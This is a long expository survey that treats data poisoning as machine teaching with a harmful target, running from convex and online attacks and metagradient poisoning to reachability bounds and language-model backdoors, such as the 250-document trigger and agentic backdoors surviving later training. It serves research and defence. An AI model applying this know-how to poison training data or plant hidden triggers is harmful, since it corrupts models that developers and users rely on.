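D₀ is the original training set and D is the manipulated one. The risk R measures how far the trained model is from what the attacker wants, for example as the squared distance to a target θ*. The effort E measures how much the attacker has changed the data, since larger changes may be harder to make or easier to notice. The attacker can also face hard limits, such as a maximum of B changed examples. A teacher who builds a training set from scratch has the same problem, except that D₀ is empty and the effort is the number of examples.

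The attacker cannot set θ̂ directly and would have to retrain the learner to evaluate each candidate training set. Such two-level problems are NP-hard in general. Mei and Zhu avoid the nested search when the learner's training objective is convex (bowl-shaped). The gradient is zero at the minimum of such an objective, so they can replace the inner training problem with an equation relating the data to the model. For learners with constraints, such as SVMs, the corresponding equations are the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) conditions. By differentiating these equations, the attacker can calculate how a small change in any example would change the trained model.

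Ridge regression with λ = 1 shows how this works. From the single example (2, 2), the learner fits a slope of 0.8. If the attacker may change only the input x, the slope θ always satisfies

(θx − 2)x + θ = 0

Differentiating with respect to x gives

(2θx − 2) + (x² + 1) dθ/dx = 0

At x = 2 and θ = 0.8, this equation becomes 1.2 + 5 dθ/dx = 0, so dθ/dx = −0.24. Raising the input by 0.1 therefore lowers the slope by about 0.024. An attacker who wants a slope of 0.5 can raise the input slightly, retrain, recompute the derivative and repeat until the input reaches about 3.73. If larger changes take more effort, the attacker does better to stop earlier. With a risk of ½(θ − 0.5)² and an effort of 0.05(x − 2)², the input that minimizes their sum is about 2.42, which gives a slope of 0.71.

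### Wine, spam and lake ice

Mei and Zhu tried the method on three learners, using invented goals for the attacks. In two of the attacks, the attacker could change any feature of any example but not the labels.

The first was the attack on the wine classifier, an SVM trained on 11 measurements of each of 1,600 wines. Mei and Zhu trained a second SVM on labels that depended only on alcohol, and used it as the target model. Their attack brought the learner to this target with an effort of 370, mostly by changing the alcohol values. A simpler attack, which moved each wine the shortest distance that would make it fit the target perfectly, needed an effort of 515.

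The second victim was a logistic regression spam filter trained on 4,601 emails, and the attacker wanted it to ignore the word "credit". Deleting the word from every email would achieve this with an effort of 390, but the optimized attack needed 232. It lowered the frequency of "credit" in spam and raised it in legitimate mail until the word no longer helped tell the two apart.

The third attack targeted a linear regression of the number of days that Lake Mendota in Wisconsin was frozen each year from 1900 to 2000. The fitted line fell by 0.1 days per year, and the attacker wanted to hide this warming trend by changing the recorded numbers. When the attacker's effort was measured as the sum of the squared changes, the best attack adjusted every year's record. When it was measured as the sum of the absolute changes, the best attack changed only the last year's record, by a large amount.

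The same thing happens with a line through the origin fitted to (1, 1), (2, 2) and (3, 3). To flatten the line with the smallest total squared change, the attacker lowers the labels by 1, 2 and 3, which makes them all zero. To flatten it with the smallest total absolute change, the attacker lowers only the third label, from 3 to about −1.67. The total absolute change is then about 4.67 instead of 6, because a label affects the slope more when its input is larger.

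These results support the claim that teaching and poisoning share a formula, but they are less informative about attackers with little control over the data. Mei and Zhu let the attacker alter every wine and every email, penalized only the size of the changes, and set no poisoning budget.

Label flips need a different method because a jump from one class to another has no derivative. *Some Submodular Data-Poisoning Attacks on Machine Learners* (Mei and Zhu, 2015) assigns each possible flip a cost and a gain, where the gain is how much better the target model would fit the data after the flip. The attacker looks for the set of flips with the highest total gain within a budget. This is the knapsack problem, which is NP-hard, but a greedy method that repeatedly takes the flip with the most gain per unit of cost is guaranteed to reach at least 39 percent of the maximum gain. On 699 records of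 breast tumors, greedy selection increased the total gain much faster than random flips did. However, a high gain only favors the target model and does not guarantee that the learner will reach it.

Mei and Zhu also consider an attacker who can only add items from a pool of normal-looking documents, all of which will receive a positive label. The learner gives each new input the label of its nearest training example, so an added document changes the prediction for every input that was closest to a negative example and is now closest to that document. The attacker wants the chosen documents to cover as many such inputs as possible. This problem is closely related to set cover, to which Goldman and Kearns reduced the search for a smallest teaching set. In this case, at least, the teacher and the attacker face the same kind of computational difficulty.

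This second paper calls an attack "attractive" if it has a particular target model and "repulsive" if the attacker only wants the learner to end up far from the model it would otherwise have learned. The document attack is repulsive. Repulsive attacks fit the broad definition of machine teaching as optimizing data, but they are less like ordinary teaching, in which the teacher has something specific to convey.

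### Steering a learner step by step

When a learner updates after each example, the attacker has a series of decisions to make. In *An Optimal Control View of Adversarial Machine Learning*, Zhu (2018) uses control theory to describe these decisions as a problem of steering the learner, as Lessard and colleagues did for a teacher's decisions.

| Control theory | Teacher | Attacker |
|---|---|---|
| State | The learner's current parameters | The same |
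| Dynamics | The learner's update rule | The same |
| Control input | The next example | The next example, possibly altered |
| Running cost | 1 for each example | The size of each alteration |
| Final cost | Distance from a good model | Distance from a harmful model |

For a batch learner, the whole training set is a single control input, and the problem reduces to Mei and Zhu's two-level problem. The final cost can be defined without a target model. For example, the attacker might only require that the learner classify one particular future input as positive with a given confidence. Zhu also applies the framework to defenders who make a model more robust by adding deliberately misleading inputs, with correct labels, to its training data.

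Wang and Chaudhuri (2018), in *Data Poisoning Attacks against Online Learning*, computed attacks on a linear classifier trained with one gradient step per example. Their attacker knows the entire data stream in advance, including its order, and may alter up to K examples within a bounded range. These attacks can't be computed from the KKT conditions, because the final parameters are the result of the last step and need not minimize the total loss. Wang and Chaudhuri instead used the chain rule to follow each example's influence through later updates.

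This influence depends on the example's position and on the learning rate. Take a learner that estimates a single number with the update w ← w − η(w − y), where y is the example's label. Raising one label by 1 moves w by η immediately, and each later step multiplies that displacement by 1 − η. With η = 0.1 and 20 examples, raising the last label by 1 moves the final estimate by 0.1, but raising the first moves it by only 0.014. If η is instead 0.5/t at step t, the first label has more influence, moving the estimate by 0.125 compared with 0.025 for the last.

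Wang and Chaudhuri found the same pattern in streams of 400 examples. When only the final classifier mattered, the attacks concentrated near the end of the stream if the learning rate was constant or fell slowly, and near the beginning if it fell quickly. Learners with quickly falling rates were also the most vulnerable, probably because they depended heavily on a few early examples. On handwritten digits, pictures of footwear and spam, attacks that accounted for the order of examples did more damage than label flips or an attack designed for batch learners. These attacks had no clear advantage on a simple two-dimensional dataset.

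Knowing the whole stream is a large advantage, and it makes the online problem much like an offline one. Margiotta, Goldt and Sanguinetti (2023), in *Attacks on Online Learners*, study an attacker who sees each batch only as it arrives. (In their terminology, the "teacher" is the source of the true labels, and the attacker is a third party.) The attacker replaces each true label y with the blend

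(1 − a)y + ay*

where y* is the label that the target model would give. At a = 0 the label is unchanged, and at a = 1 it is the target label. The attacker pays for the learner's distance from the target and also for the alterations, at a price C. A low price corresponds to a strong attack.

For a linear learner and very large batches, the best long-run value of a follows from a short calculation. If a stays constant, the learner settles a fraction a of the way from the true model to the target. The cost per step is then proportional to

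(1 − a)² + Ca²

which is smallest at a = 1/(1 + C). As the price falls, the learner's parameters move smoothly toward the target.

Accuracy, in contrast, drops suddenly at a critical attack strength. If the target model gives every input the opposite of its true label, its parameters are −θ when the true ones are θ, and the learner ends up at (1 − 2a)θ. This is about 0.05θ when C = 1.1, so every prediction has the right sign, and about −0.05θ when C = 0.9, so every prediction is wrong. Margiotta and colleagues prove that accuracy drops from 100 percent to zero at C = 1. The drop is sudden because accuracy depends only on the signs of the predictions, so it is a poor measure of how abruptly the learner itself changes.

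This threshold also applies only to an attacker who can alter every label. If the attacker can alter only a fraction ρ of the labels in each large batch, the effective value of C becomes C/ρ. With 1 percent of the labels, C must fall to 0.01 for the learner to get halfway to the target, and the altered labels must then be 50 times as far from the truth as the target labels are.

A greedy attacker who looked only one step ahead did nearly as well as one who knew all the future data. This is surprising because Lessard and colleagues showed that a greedy teacher can fall far behind the best sequence. One possible reason is that this attacker must hold the learner near a target indefinitely, while the teacher must get it there in as few steps as possible. The attacker also adjusted the weight of the next step to suit the learner's speed.

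Greedy attacks worked better on small batches. In theory, with C = 1, the average learner ends up 75 percent of the way to the target when examples arrive one at a time, and 50 percent of the way when batches are very large. With single examples, the attacker can save the larger alterations for the examples where they have the most effect.

Experiments on real images agreed with the main predictions. Margiotta and colleagues attacked logistic regression and a small convolutional network that distinguished the digits 1 and 7, as well as the last layers of two larger networks that distinguished cats from dogs. In every case, accuracy fell steeply once the attack was strong enough.

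### Differentiating through the training of a deep network

Muñoz-González, Paudice and colleagues (2017) argue in *Towards Poisoning of Deep Learning Algorithms with Back-gradient Optimization* that Mei and Zhu's shortcut fails for deep networks for two reasons. Its direct form uses a matrix with one row and one column for every parameter, or about 200 billion entries for a network with only 450,000 parameters. The shortcut also requires training to reach an exact minimum, and network training usually stops before that.

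A learner that stops early can respond differently to a changed label than one that finishes training. Suppose the toy learner with η = 0.1 starts at zero and takes two steps on the example (2, 6). It reaches a slope of 1.92. If the label were 7, it would reach 2.24, so raising the label by 1 raises the slope by 0.32. The optimality condition gives a slope of y/x, and therefore an increase of 0.5, which is correct only for a learner that trains to the end.

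Muñoz-González and colleagues therefore applied the chain rule backward through the training steps. To save memory, they recovered the earlier parameters by running the updates in reverse. When the attacker controlled 15 percent of the training data, the error of two linear spam filters rose to as much as 30 percent, and that of a small neural network to 25 percent.

The attack, which added ten poison examples to 1,000 genuine ones, only slightly raised the error of a convolutional network that recognized three handwritten digits. The same kind of attack on logistic regression raised the error from 2 to 4.3 percent. Muñoz-González and colleagues took this as a sign that deep networks might be more resistant, but cautioned that they had not tested them extensively.

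Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent*, made the calculation practical for much larger models. A metagradient is the derivative of a trained model's performance with respect to some part of its training setup, such as the pixels of the training images. Computing it requires the learner's state at every training step, in reverse order. Their program stores a few of these states and repeats parts of the training to recover the rest. For 1,024 steps, it could store only roughly 20 states if it ran the training about 11 times.

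Engstrom and colleagues tested a repulsive attack on CIFAR-10, in which the attacker could replace 1,000 of the 40,000 training images, or 2.5 percent. The attack started from genuine images and changed their pixels and labels over many rounds. In each round, the researchers trained a network from new random starting parameters on reshuffled data, then adjusted the poisoned images and labels in the direction that would increase the loss on a separate set of images. Test accuracy fell from 92.4 percent to 78 percent. A single-layer network reaches 83 percent on the clean data, so the attack more than canceled the deeper network's advantage.

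The best earlier method, gradient canceling, reduced accuracy by less than one point in the same test. It first finds parameters that perform badly, then designs poison examples whose gradients cancel those of the genuine data at those parameters, so that a learner that reached them would stay there. The reported drops were larger when gradient canceling was introduced, but Engstrom and colleagues required every poison example to be a valid image, with pixel values in the normal range.

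Gradient canceling is the more literal example of teaching with a harmful target because it starts by choosing a target model, whereas the metagradient attack has no target model and only increases the loss. The metagradient attack's success is good evidence that an attacker can poison a learner by optimizing the data while accounting for how the learner trains on it. It is weaker evidence that an attacker can make a deep network learn a particular harmful model, because that also depends on whether so few poison examples can produce that model.

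The same paper supports the common framework more directly, because Engstrom and colleagues also used metagradients to improve models. They started with about 270,000 examples of instructions and responses and chose how many times to include each one when training Gemma-2B, a small language model from Google. Compared with training on all the data, this raised the model's score from 41.2 to 42.5 percent on a test of general knowledge and from 35.2 to 36.7 percent on a test of reasoning. This procedure changes how often examples appear, while the poisoning procedure changes their content, but both follow the derivative of the final loss with respect to the data, downward to improve the model and upward to poison it.

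### The smooth-training assumption

The 78 percent result depends on a learner that Engstrom and colleagues modified to make the attack easier to compute. With ordinary training, metagradients were often infinite or otherwise useless, because a tiny change in the data could greatly alter the effect of changing an example. A derivative predicts the effect of a small change, so it is unreliable when effects vary this erratically.

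They therefore looked for versions of the learner whose metagradients change gradually, a property they call metasmoothness. Widening the network, scaling down its final output, and moving its normalization layers ahead of the activation functions all helped. The smoothest versions were nearly as accurate as the most accurate ones, so a developer might choose one anyway, but an attacker normally cannot make that choice for the developer.

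To see how much this mattered, Engstrom and colleagues trained a standard network on data that included the finished poison images. Its accuracy fell from 92.8 percent to 82.6 percent, a drop of 10.2 points, compared with 14.4 for the smooth learner. The poison therefore kept about 70 percent of its effect, so smoothness mattered much more for computing the poison than for making it work, at least between two learners this similar.

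### Full knowledge and a solvable problem

To compute the best poison, an attacker has to know how the learner will respond to it. Mei and Zhu assume the attacker fully knows the learning algorithm, including the strength of the SVM's penalty. They call this a strong assumption that serves as a starting point. Wang and Chaudhuri's attacker also knows the order of the data and any defenses. The metagradient attacker has the training set and a procedure for reproducing the training, but not the random seed.

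The control view does allow for an attacker who doesn't fully know how the learner works. Zhu points out that a controller can plan for the worst case or use reinforcement learning, which means trying inputs and observing how the system responds. Reinforcement learning requires the attacker to probe the learner repeatedly. In Margiotta and colleagues' experiments, it needed longer streams of data and more computing power than the greedy attack but performed worse. For a two-layer network, it was practical only when the attacker's program observed just the final layer.

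Even with full knowledge, the optimization may be too hard to solve. Zhu says that a unified view "does not automatically produce efficient solutions". Mei and Zhu, for example, needed a convex learner, and Engstrom and colleagues needed a smooth one. An attacker may also have to solve an easier problem than the one they care about. Wang and Chaudhuri had to replace the error rate with a smooth substitute, because small changes in the parameters usually leave the error rate unchanged.

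When an attack of this kind fails, it is hard to tell whether the learner is resistant or the search was poor. Gradient methods can stop at a solution that is only better than those close to it. On CIFAR-10, metagradients found 1,000 valid images that did much harm, after the weak results of gradient canceling could have suggested that 1,000 were too few. Writing poisoning as a teaching problem also does not show that a harmful solution exists for a given budget. Showing that requires knowing how much the remaining genuine examples limit the models an attacker can produce.

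## The view that a small share of the data makes poisoning a different problem

A learner that returns the mean of its training values will return 0 if it has 100 genuine values, half of them −1 and half +1. An attacker who wants a higher answer is allowed to add five values between −1 and 1. The best choice is +1 for all five, which raises the mean only to 5/105, or about 0.048. A teacher who supplies the whole training set can get any answer from −1 to 1, for instance 0.7 from the single value 0.7.

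This attacker already knows everything about the learner, so only a larger budget would help. Reaching a mean of 0.5 takes 100 added values, as many as there are genuine ones, and reaching 0.9 takes 900. No number of added values can bring the mean to exactly 1. This attacker can only add values, and one who could delete or reweight the genuine ones would face other limits.

People who regard poisoning as a separate problem start from this asymmetry.

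### When poison can cancel the genuine data

Lu, Kamath and Yu (2023), in *Exploring the Limits of Model-Targeted Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks*, give a general condition for reachability. Let p be the share of poison in the combined training set. A target model θ is reachable if some permitted set of poison examples satisfies

(1 − p) × (average genuine gradient at θ) + p × (average poison gradient at θ) = 0

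The total gradient at θ is then zero, so a learner that reaches θ stays there. If the loss is convex, training also ends at θ. A neural network might stop somewhere else, because its gradient can be zero at many points.

For the mean learner, the loss on a value z is ½(θ − z)² and the gradient is θ − z. The genuine values average 0. If the poison values average m, the condition becomes

(1 − p)θ + p(θ − m) = 0, or θ = pm

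Since m cannot exceed 1, the target cannot exceed the poison share, which is 5/105 when five values are added to 100 genuine ones. At p = 1 there are no genuine values, so θ = m. This is the teacher's case, since the teacher chooses all the data.

As a defender of the teaching view can point out, the reachability condition is Mei and Zhu's optimality equation with part of the training set held fixed, so the two problems share their mathematics. But Mei and Zhu's method returns the best training set it can find, however far the resulting model is from the target, while the reachability condition tests whether any training set produces the target.

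The limit on the size of each value matters as much as the limit on the number of values. Without it, the attacker could move the mean to 0.5 by adding the single value 50.5. Lu and colleagues show that least-squares regression has the same weakness, since an attacker can reach any target with an arbitrarily small share of poison if inputs and labels can be arbitrarily large.

Most classifiers are harder to move, because their losses limit what one example can do. Suppose a logistic regression learner has a single weight w and predicts a positive label when wx is above zero. All 100 genuine examples have the input 1 and a positive label. The attacker wants w = −1, which gets every one of them wrong. At this target each genuine example has a gradient of −0.73, or −73 in total. The attacker adds examples with a positive input x and a negative label, whose gradient at the target is

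x/(1 + eˣ)

A larger input increases the example's effect on the gradient for a given error, but the target model also fits the example better, so the error is smaller. The gradient peaks at about 0.28, when x is about 1.28. Even an attacker who can choose any input therefore needs 263 poison examples to cancel 100 genuine ones.

For logistic regression with unrestricted inputs, Lu and colleagues prove that the attacker needs at least

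⟨w, g⟩ / 0.28

poison examples per genuine example, where g is the average genuine gradient at the target w. If the inner product is negative, any amount of poison is enough. Anyone with the clean data and a target in mind can compute this threshold without training a model. With restricted inputs the attacker may need more, and for neural networks a similar threshold is necessary but might not be sufficient.

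A threshold for one harmful model does not apply to every harmful model. In the same example, w = −0.01 also gets every genuine example wrong, though by a small margin. An attacker can reach it with two poison examples whose inputs are about 82. If inputs cannot exceed 1, reaching it takes about 101 poison examples, so they must outnumber the genuine ones.

Lu and colleagues tested their thresholds on models that they had damaged by overwriting the parameters, without poison or retraining. For logistic regression on handwritten digits, the damaged model was 71 percentage points less accurate than the original, and the threshold was 115 poison images per 100 genuine ones. They then used gradient canceling to look for poison that would produce this model through training. At the threshold, accuracy fell by 70 points. But it had already fallen by 23 points with 3 poison images per 100 genuine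 ones, and by 64 points with 10, so most of the damage occurred without reaching the target model.

Those figures depend on extreme inputs. When the researchers clipped the poison to the range of the genuine images, the drop with 10 poison images per 100 shrank from 64 points to 27. The metagradient results on CIFAR-10 showed that an attack may be weak only because the search for it was poor. The threshold can rule out a better attack, but only on a specified target.

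### Counting the points an attacker needs

*Model-Targeted Poisoning Attacks with Provable Convergence* gives an attack for convex learners and a lower bound on the number of poisoning points any attack would need. The attack repeatedly trains the learner on the data so far, finds the point where the current model's loss most exceeds the target model's, and adds that point to the data. As the number of added points grows, the trained model approaches the target.

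The lower bound comes from comparing the target θ* with a rival model θ. If the learner has no penalty on its parameters, the number of poison points must be at least

[L(θ*) − L(θ)] / max [ℓ(θ) − ℓ(θ*)]

Here L is the total loss on the genuine data, and the maximum is over all points the attacker could add. The numerator is the rival's advantage on the genuine data, and the denominator is the most that a single poison point can reduce that advantage. If the attacker adds fewer points than this ratio, the rival still has a lower total loss on the combined data, so the learner would not choose the target.

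For the mean learner and a target of 0.5, the obvious rival is 0, the mean of the genuine values. Its advantage over the target on the genuine data is 12.5, and each added value of +1 offsets 0.375 of that, so the attacker needs at least 34 points. A rival of 0.4 raises the bound to 82. As the rival approaches 0.5, the bound approaches 100, the exact number required. Rivals closer to the target take more points to eliminate because each poison point barely distinguishes them from the target.

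The experiments used SVMs, and the attacker could add any valid input with any label. The number of points needed varied greatly across datasets.

| Training data | Attacker's target | Points used | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15,682 census records | One group of low earners classified as high earners | 1,866 | 1,667 |
| 13,007 images of the digits 1 and 7 | About 5 percent error | 1,737 | 874 |
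| The same digits | About 15 percent error | 6,192 | 4,904 |
| 1,800 images of dogs and fish | About 10 percent error | 32 | 15 |
| The same dogs and fish | About 30 percent error | 169 | 83 |

The attack on the census records was close to the best possible, but it still required poison equal to 12 percent of the genuine data. For the dogs and fish, less than 2 percent was enough to raise the error rate from 1.5 to about 10 percent. These bounds apply only to the models the attack produced. Another model with the same error rate might require fewer poison points, especially if it fits the genuine data better, because the rival's advantage would be smaller.

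### Changing a single prediction

An attacker who wants only one wrong prediction can leave the model almost unchanged everywhere else, so the genuine data do less to counteract the attack. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?*, tested such attacks on a CIFAR-10 classifier. The attacker knew the clean data and the training procedure, and could make changes too small for a person to notice to 1 percent of the training images, without changing their labels. The researchers tried to get each of 100 airplane test images classified as each of the nine other classes, with eight training runs per attempt.

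The attacks succeeded 79 percent of the time on average, but few of the 900 combinations of image and false class had a success rate close to that. The attack worked in every run for 59 percent of the combinations, and less than 40 percent of the time for 17 percent of them. An average over randomly chosen targets is therefore a poor guide to whether an attacker could change a particular prediction.

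Part of the variation was predictable from clean training. Xu and colleagues trained the network 100 times on clean data and recorded how often it classified each test image correctly during training. Attacks succeeded 47 percent of the time on the airplanes it classified correctly most often, and 94 percent of the time on those it classified correctly least often. An image whose predicted class fluctuates during ordinary training is probably near a boundary between classes, so a small change to the model can change how it is classified.

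Smaller budgets often made these differences larger. For dog images, attacks at a 1 percent budget succeeded 96 percent of the time on the most consistently classified images and 99 percent on the least. At a 0.1 percent budget, the rates fell to 26 and 66 percent. The pattern did not hold for TinyImageNet, which has 200 classes and only 500 training images in each. Xu and colleagues attribute this to underfitting, which made the clean training runs too noisy to be informative.

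They also computed the threshold of Lu and colleagues for each prediction, using a model that they had changed just enough to get that one image wrong. The average thresholds were between about 0.04 and 0.34 percent, compared with about 100 percent or more for the models with broad damage. Their formula gives values about four times lower than the one Lu and colleagues used for that comparison, but this accounts for only a small part of the difference. In both cases, the threshold depends on how strongly the genuine data favor other models over the target, so poisoning at 1 percent can be far too little to cause broad damage but more than enough to cause a single error.

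### Backdoors that clean data do not dilute

If poison had to make up a fixed share of the training data, larger language models would be harder to attack, because developers usually train them on more text and the attacker would have to write more poison to match. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested this assumption by training 72 language models from scratch. The models had between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, and the standard runs used about 20 tokens (short pieces of text) per parameter. The backdoor was meant to make a model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase and write normally otherwise.

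With 250 poisoned documents, the backdoor worked at every model size. These documents made up 0.0035 percent of the training text for the smallest model and 0.00016 percent for the largest, which was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text. With 100 documents, the backdoor did not work reliably in any model. With 500, it appeared at a similar stage of training in all of them.

The amount of clean text also made little difference to models of the same size. This matters because larger models may learn more from each example, which could have hidden some dilution. Souly and colleagues trained the two smaller models on half and on twice the standard amount, and the backdoor still appeared after about the same number of poisoned documents. They found the same in fine-tuning, the further training that adapts a finished model to a task. When they fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter model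 to comply with harmful requests only if a trigger was present, increasing the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 had little effect on the attack.

A small change to the mean learner shows why a trigger might escape dilution. Suppose the learner returns θ for an ordinary input and θ + v for an input with a marker. It trains on the 100 genuine values, none of which has the marker, and on five poison values of +1, all of which do. The loss on the genuine values doesn't depend on v, so their gradient with respect to v is zero and they do nothing to offset the poison's effect on it. Whether there are 100 genuine values or a million with the same mean, the learner ends with θ = 0 and v = 1, so it returns 0 without the marker and 1 with it.

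The learner may still need a minimum number of poison examples. If it has a penalty of weight λ on v² and many genuine values, then k poison values give

v = k/(k + λ)

With λ = 100, five poison values bring v to only 0.05, while 250 bring it to 0.71. The formula does not include the number of genuine values. This is only an analogy, because a language model has no separate parameter for a trigger phrase, but training on clean text that never contains the phrase should do little to change the model's response to it.

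Seddik and Seddik (2026), in *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?*, solve a less artificial case, in which a single neuron learns to separate two clouds of points. They ask how strong a trigger has to be, where strength means how far the trigger shifts an input. If the neuron can respond only linearly, an attacker who cuts the share of poison by a factor of 100 needs a trigger 10 times as strong. If it can also form a new feature that detects the trigger, 3.2 times is enough. In both cases, accuracy on clean inputs hardly changes. A smaller share of poison still requires a stronger trigger in this model, so it explains why dilution might have a weak effect, but not why Souly and colleagues saw almost no effect.

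General damage to a language model depends on the share of poison. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (Halder, Dey and Pehlevan, 2026) proves that the extra loss on clean data normally grows with the square of the share when the share is small and the model is smooth. This is because the parameters move in proportion to the share and the loss is flat at its minimum. In the original mean learner, five added values raise the average loss on the genuine data by 0.0011, and ten raise it by 0.0041, nearly four times as much. In the language models trained for the paper, damage also rose as a power of the share, but the exponent was not a whole number and changed with model size and training time.

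A backdoored model fits clean text about as well as an unpoisoned one, so the genuine data do little to stop the learner from acquiring the backdoor. The result of Souly and colleagues therefore doesn't refute the reachability condition. It does count against using the share of poison as a general measure of an attacker's strength. For a backdoor, the number of poisoned examples is often a better guide.

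### How far the constant number extends

The figure of 250 documents applies to one simple backdoor. Anthropic, an AI company whose researchers took part in the study, says in its summary that it is unclear whether the pattern holds for models above 13 billion parameters or for more complex behavior, such as writing insecure code. Souly and colleagues did not test whether backdoors planted during initial training survive the later stages that turn a language model into an assistant. When they continued training one poisoned model on only clean text, its backdoor slowly weakened.

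Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, have since tested whether a backdoor with a more harmful behavior survives later training. They poisoned 0.1 percent of the initial training text of three models with a backdoor meant to make an agent issue a harmful command, then used clean data to train the models as agents that operate a computer. After all the clean training, the largest model, with 4 billion parameters, issued the harmful command at least once in 32 attempts for 93 percent of the test prompts. The figure was 52 percent for the 1.7-billion-parameter model and 13 percent for the smallest, with 600 million. With a different kind of trigger, it was only 10.5 percent for the largest model.

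Most of these runs used about 240 times as much poisoned text as the 250 documents. When Hu and colleagues reduced the poison to 0.0005 percent, close to the amount in the earlier study, the attack still sometimes succeeded in the largest model. Larger models were more vulnerable, but all three models trained on the same quantity of text, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of the number of poisoned examples from that of their share.

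*SilentCall* (2026) separates the number of poisoned examples from their share of the data, in 161 fine-tuning runs on a 4-billion-parameter model. The backdoor concerned the model's use of outside software tools, and the researchers counted it as installed if it worked at least 90 percent of the time. No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples reached that level, even when poison made up nearly half of the data. Installation became common at about 1,000 examples. This supports the view that the number matters, but the number needed was several times higher than 250, so it evidently depends on the behavior and the kind of training.

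A small share of the data is not always enough. *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work on models trained from human preferences, in which a general backdoor failed when less than about 5 percent of the preference data was poisoned. It also cites a case in which a model picked up a hidden preference from another model's outputs, but replacing a quarter of those outputs with clean ones almost eliminated the effect.

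### Clean data that strengthen a backdoor

Clarke and colleagues found that adding clean data can make poison more effective. They fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter language model on 5,000 poisoned examples meant to make it answer in German whenever a prompt contained a certain name. The model never did this when trained on the poisoned examples alone. After the researchers added 100,000 clean examples of the same kind, it answered in German 72 percent of the time when the name was present and never when it was absent. Training on the poisoned examples alone did not produce this behavior even when it ran for as many steps as training on the largest mixture.

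The result also appeared in a small image classifier, which learned from 500 digits that had a white patch and a false label of 7. It was then tested on patched digits of kinds that had never carried a false label in training, and it misread 10 percent of them as sevens. With 9,000 clean digits added to the training data, it misread 61 percent of the same kinds of patched digits as sevens.

The mean learner with a marker can show how this might happen. When every training value is a poison value with the marker, the learner can fit them all with θ = 1 and v = 0, because the data provide no evidence that the marker matters. Adding genuine values without the marker pulls θ toward zero, and v has to make up the difference. With 250 poison values and λ = 100, v is 0.09 with 10 genuine values, 0.42 with 100 and 0.71 with 10,000. If θ stands for everything about the training task except the marker,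 v is the part that carries over when the marker appears in a different setting. Clarke and colleagues tested their language models this way, with ordinary questions unrelated to the training task, and they propose, as a simplified hypothesis, a regression model of the same form.

The clean data had to resemble the poison. In the German experiment, the effect vanished when general instructions replaced all the clean examples. The learner also needed about 500 poisoned examples, regardless of how much clean data it had. With enough poison, a smaller language model learned the backdoor without any clean data. The main experiments used only an image classifier and two fairly small language models, and the researchers did not test poisoning during initial training.

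Even so, these results complicate the view that an attacker works against the rest of the training set. A teacher who wanted to show that a name changes the correct response would include examples without the name for contrast, just as someone teaching a threshold shows one example on each side of it. In these experiments, the clean data supplied the contrasting examples.

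## Can genuine examples alone do harm?

An attacker could turn pool-based teaching against the owner of the data by leaving out genuine examples, as the teacher in Ma and colleagues did, but with a harmful target. The owner would end up with a bad model even though every label was correct and nobody had altered or invented any examples. The possible harm depends on which genuine examples are available, and giving each one a weight makes the limits easy to calculate.

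### The weighted loss

An ordinary learner minimizes the sum of its losses on the training examples. A reweighting attacker makes it minimize

L(θ) = w₁ℓ₁(θ) + w₂ℓ₂(θ) + … + wₙℓₙ(θ)

where ℓᵢ is the loss on example i and no weight is negative. As in the attack of Carreau and colleagues, whole-number weights cover dropping and repeating examples. An attacker who selects a subset gives the chosen examples a weight of 1 and all the others 0. A weight of 1.5 describes an example that the learner draws half again as often as it otherwise would.

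The effect of a single weight follows from the condition for a minimum. At the trained model θ̂, the weighted gradients add up to zero. Raising wⱼ slightly adds a little of ∇ℓⱼ to the total, and θ̂ has to move until the total is zero again. Differentiating the condition with respect to wⱼ gives

H (dθ̂/dwⱼ) + ∇ℓⱼ(θ̂) = 0, or dθ̂/dwⱼ = −H⁻¹∇ℓⱼ(θ̂)

where H is the matrix of second derivatives of the weighted loss, which measures how sharply the loss curves. Researchers call this derivative the influence function of example j. It gives an estimate of what dropping or repeating the example would do, without any retraining. Mei and Zhu differentiated the same kind of condition, but with respect to the content of an example instead of its weight.

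For the mean learner with 100 values, half −1 and half +1, the gradient on a value z is again θ − z. H, the sum of the weights, is 100, and the trained answer is 0, so the influence of each value is z/100. Adding one unit of weight to a +1 raises the answer by about 0.01, and so does removing a −1.

If the attacker drops five −1s, the estimate is therefore 0.05. The exact answer is 5/95, or about 0.053, because the remaining 95 values add up to 5. But if the attacker doubles the weight of every +1, the estimate is 50 × 0.01 = 1/2, and the exact answer is only

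(50 × 2 − 50) / 150 = 1/3

The estimate is too high because it assumes that every added unit of weight raises the answer as much as the first. Later units raise it less because the total weight grows from 100 to 150, which dilutes each addition, and because the gradient of a +1 shrinks as the answer moves toward +1. Once the answer reaches 1/3, another unit of weight on a +1 raises it by only 0.0044.

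More generally, if the attacker adds δ to the weight of every +1, the answer is δ/(2 + δ) and the estimate is δ/2. The estimate is close when δ is small, but its error grows with δ. *On Second-Order Group Influence Functions for Black-Box Predictions* (2019) adds a correction for the curvature in how the answer depends on the weights, since reweighting a whole group is rarely a small change. For the doubled weights, a correction of this kind lowers the estimate from 1/2 to 1/4, which is closer to the true answer of 1/3 but too low.

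An attacker deciding which group of examples to drop mainly needs to rank the groups correctly, and may not need accurate estimates of their effects. Koh, Ang and colleagues (2019), in *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects*, compared the predicted and actual effects of dropping many different groups from real datasets. The predictions were often far off in size, but they correlated well with the actual effects. They also show that this correlation depends on properties of the data and need not hold in general.

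### What no weighting can reach

The mean learner's exact answer is Σwz/Σw, a weighted average of the values. Because the weights cannot be negative, it always lies between −1 and +1. The first-order estimate is not limited to this range. With δ = 3, the estimate is 1.5, while the exact answer is 0.6.

Within that range, an attacker who reweights values can achieve some results that one who only adds values cannot. For example, dropping all 50 of the −1s brings the mean to exactly 1, which adding values never does. Carreau and colleagues measure an attack by the total distance of the weights from 1, so dropping the −1s uses 50 of the budget. Doubling the +1s uses the same amount but brings the mean only to 1/3.

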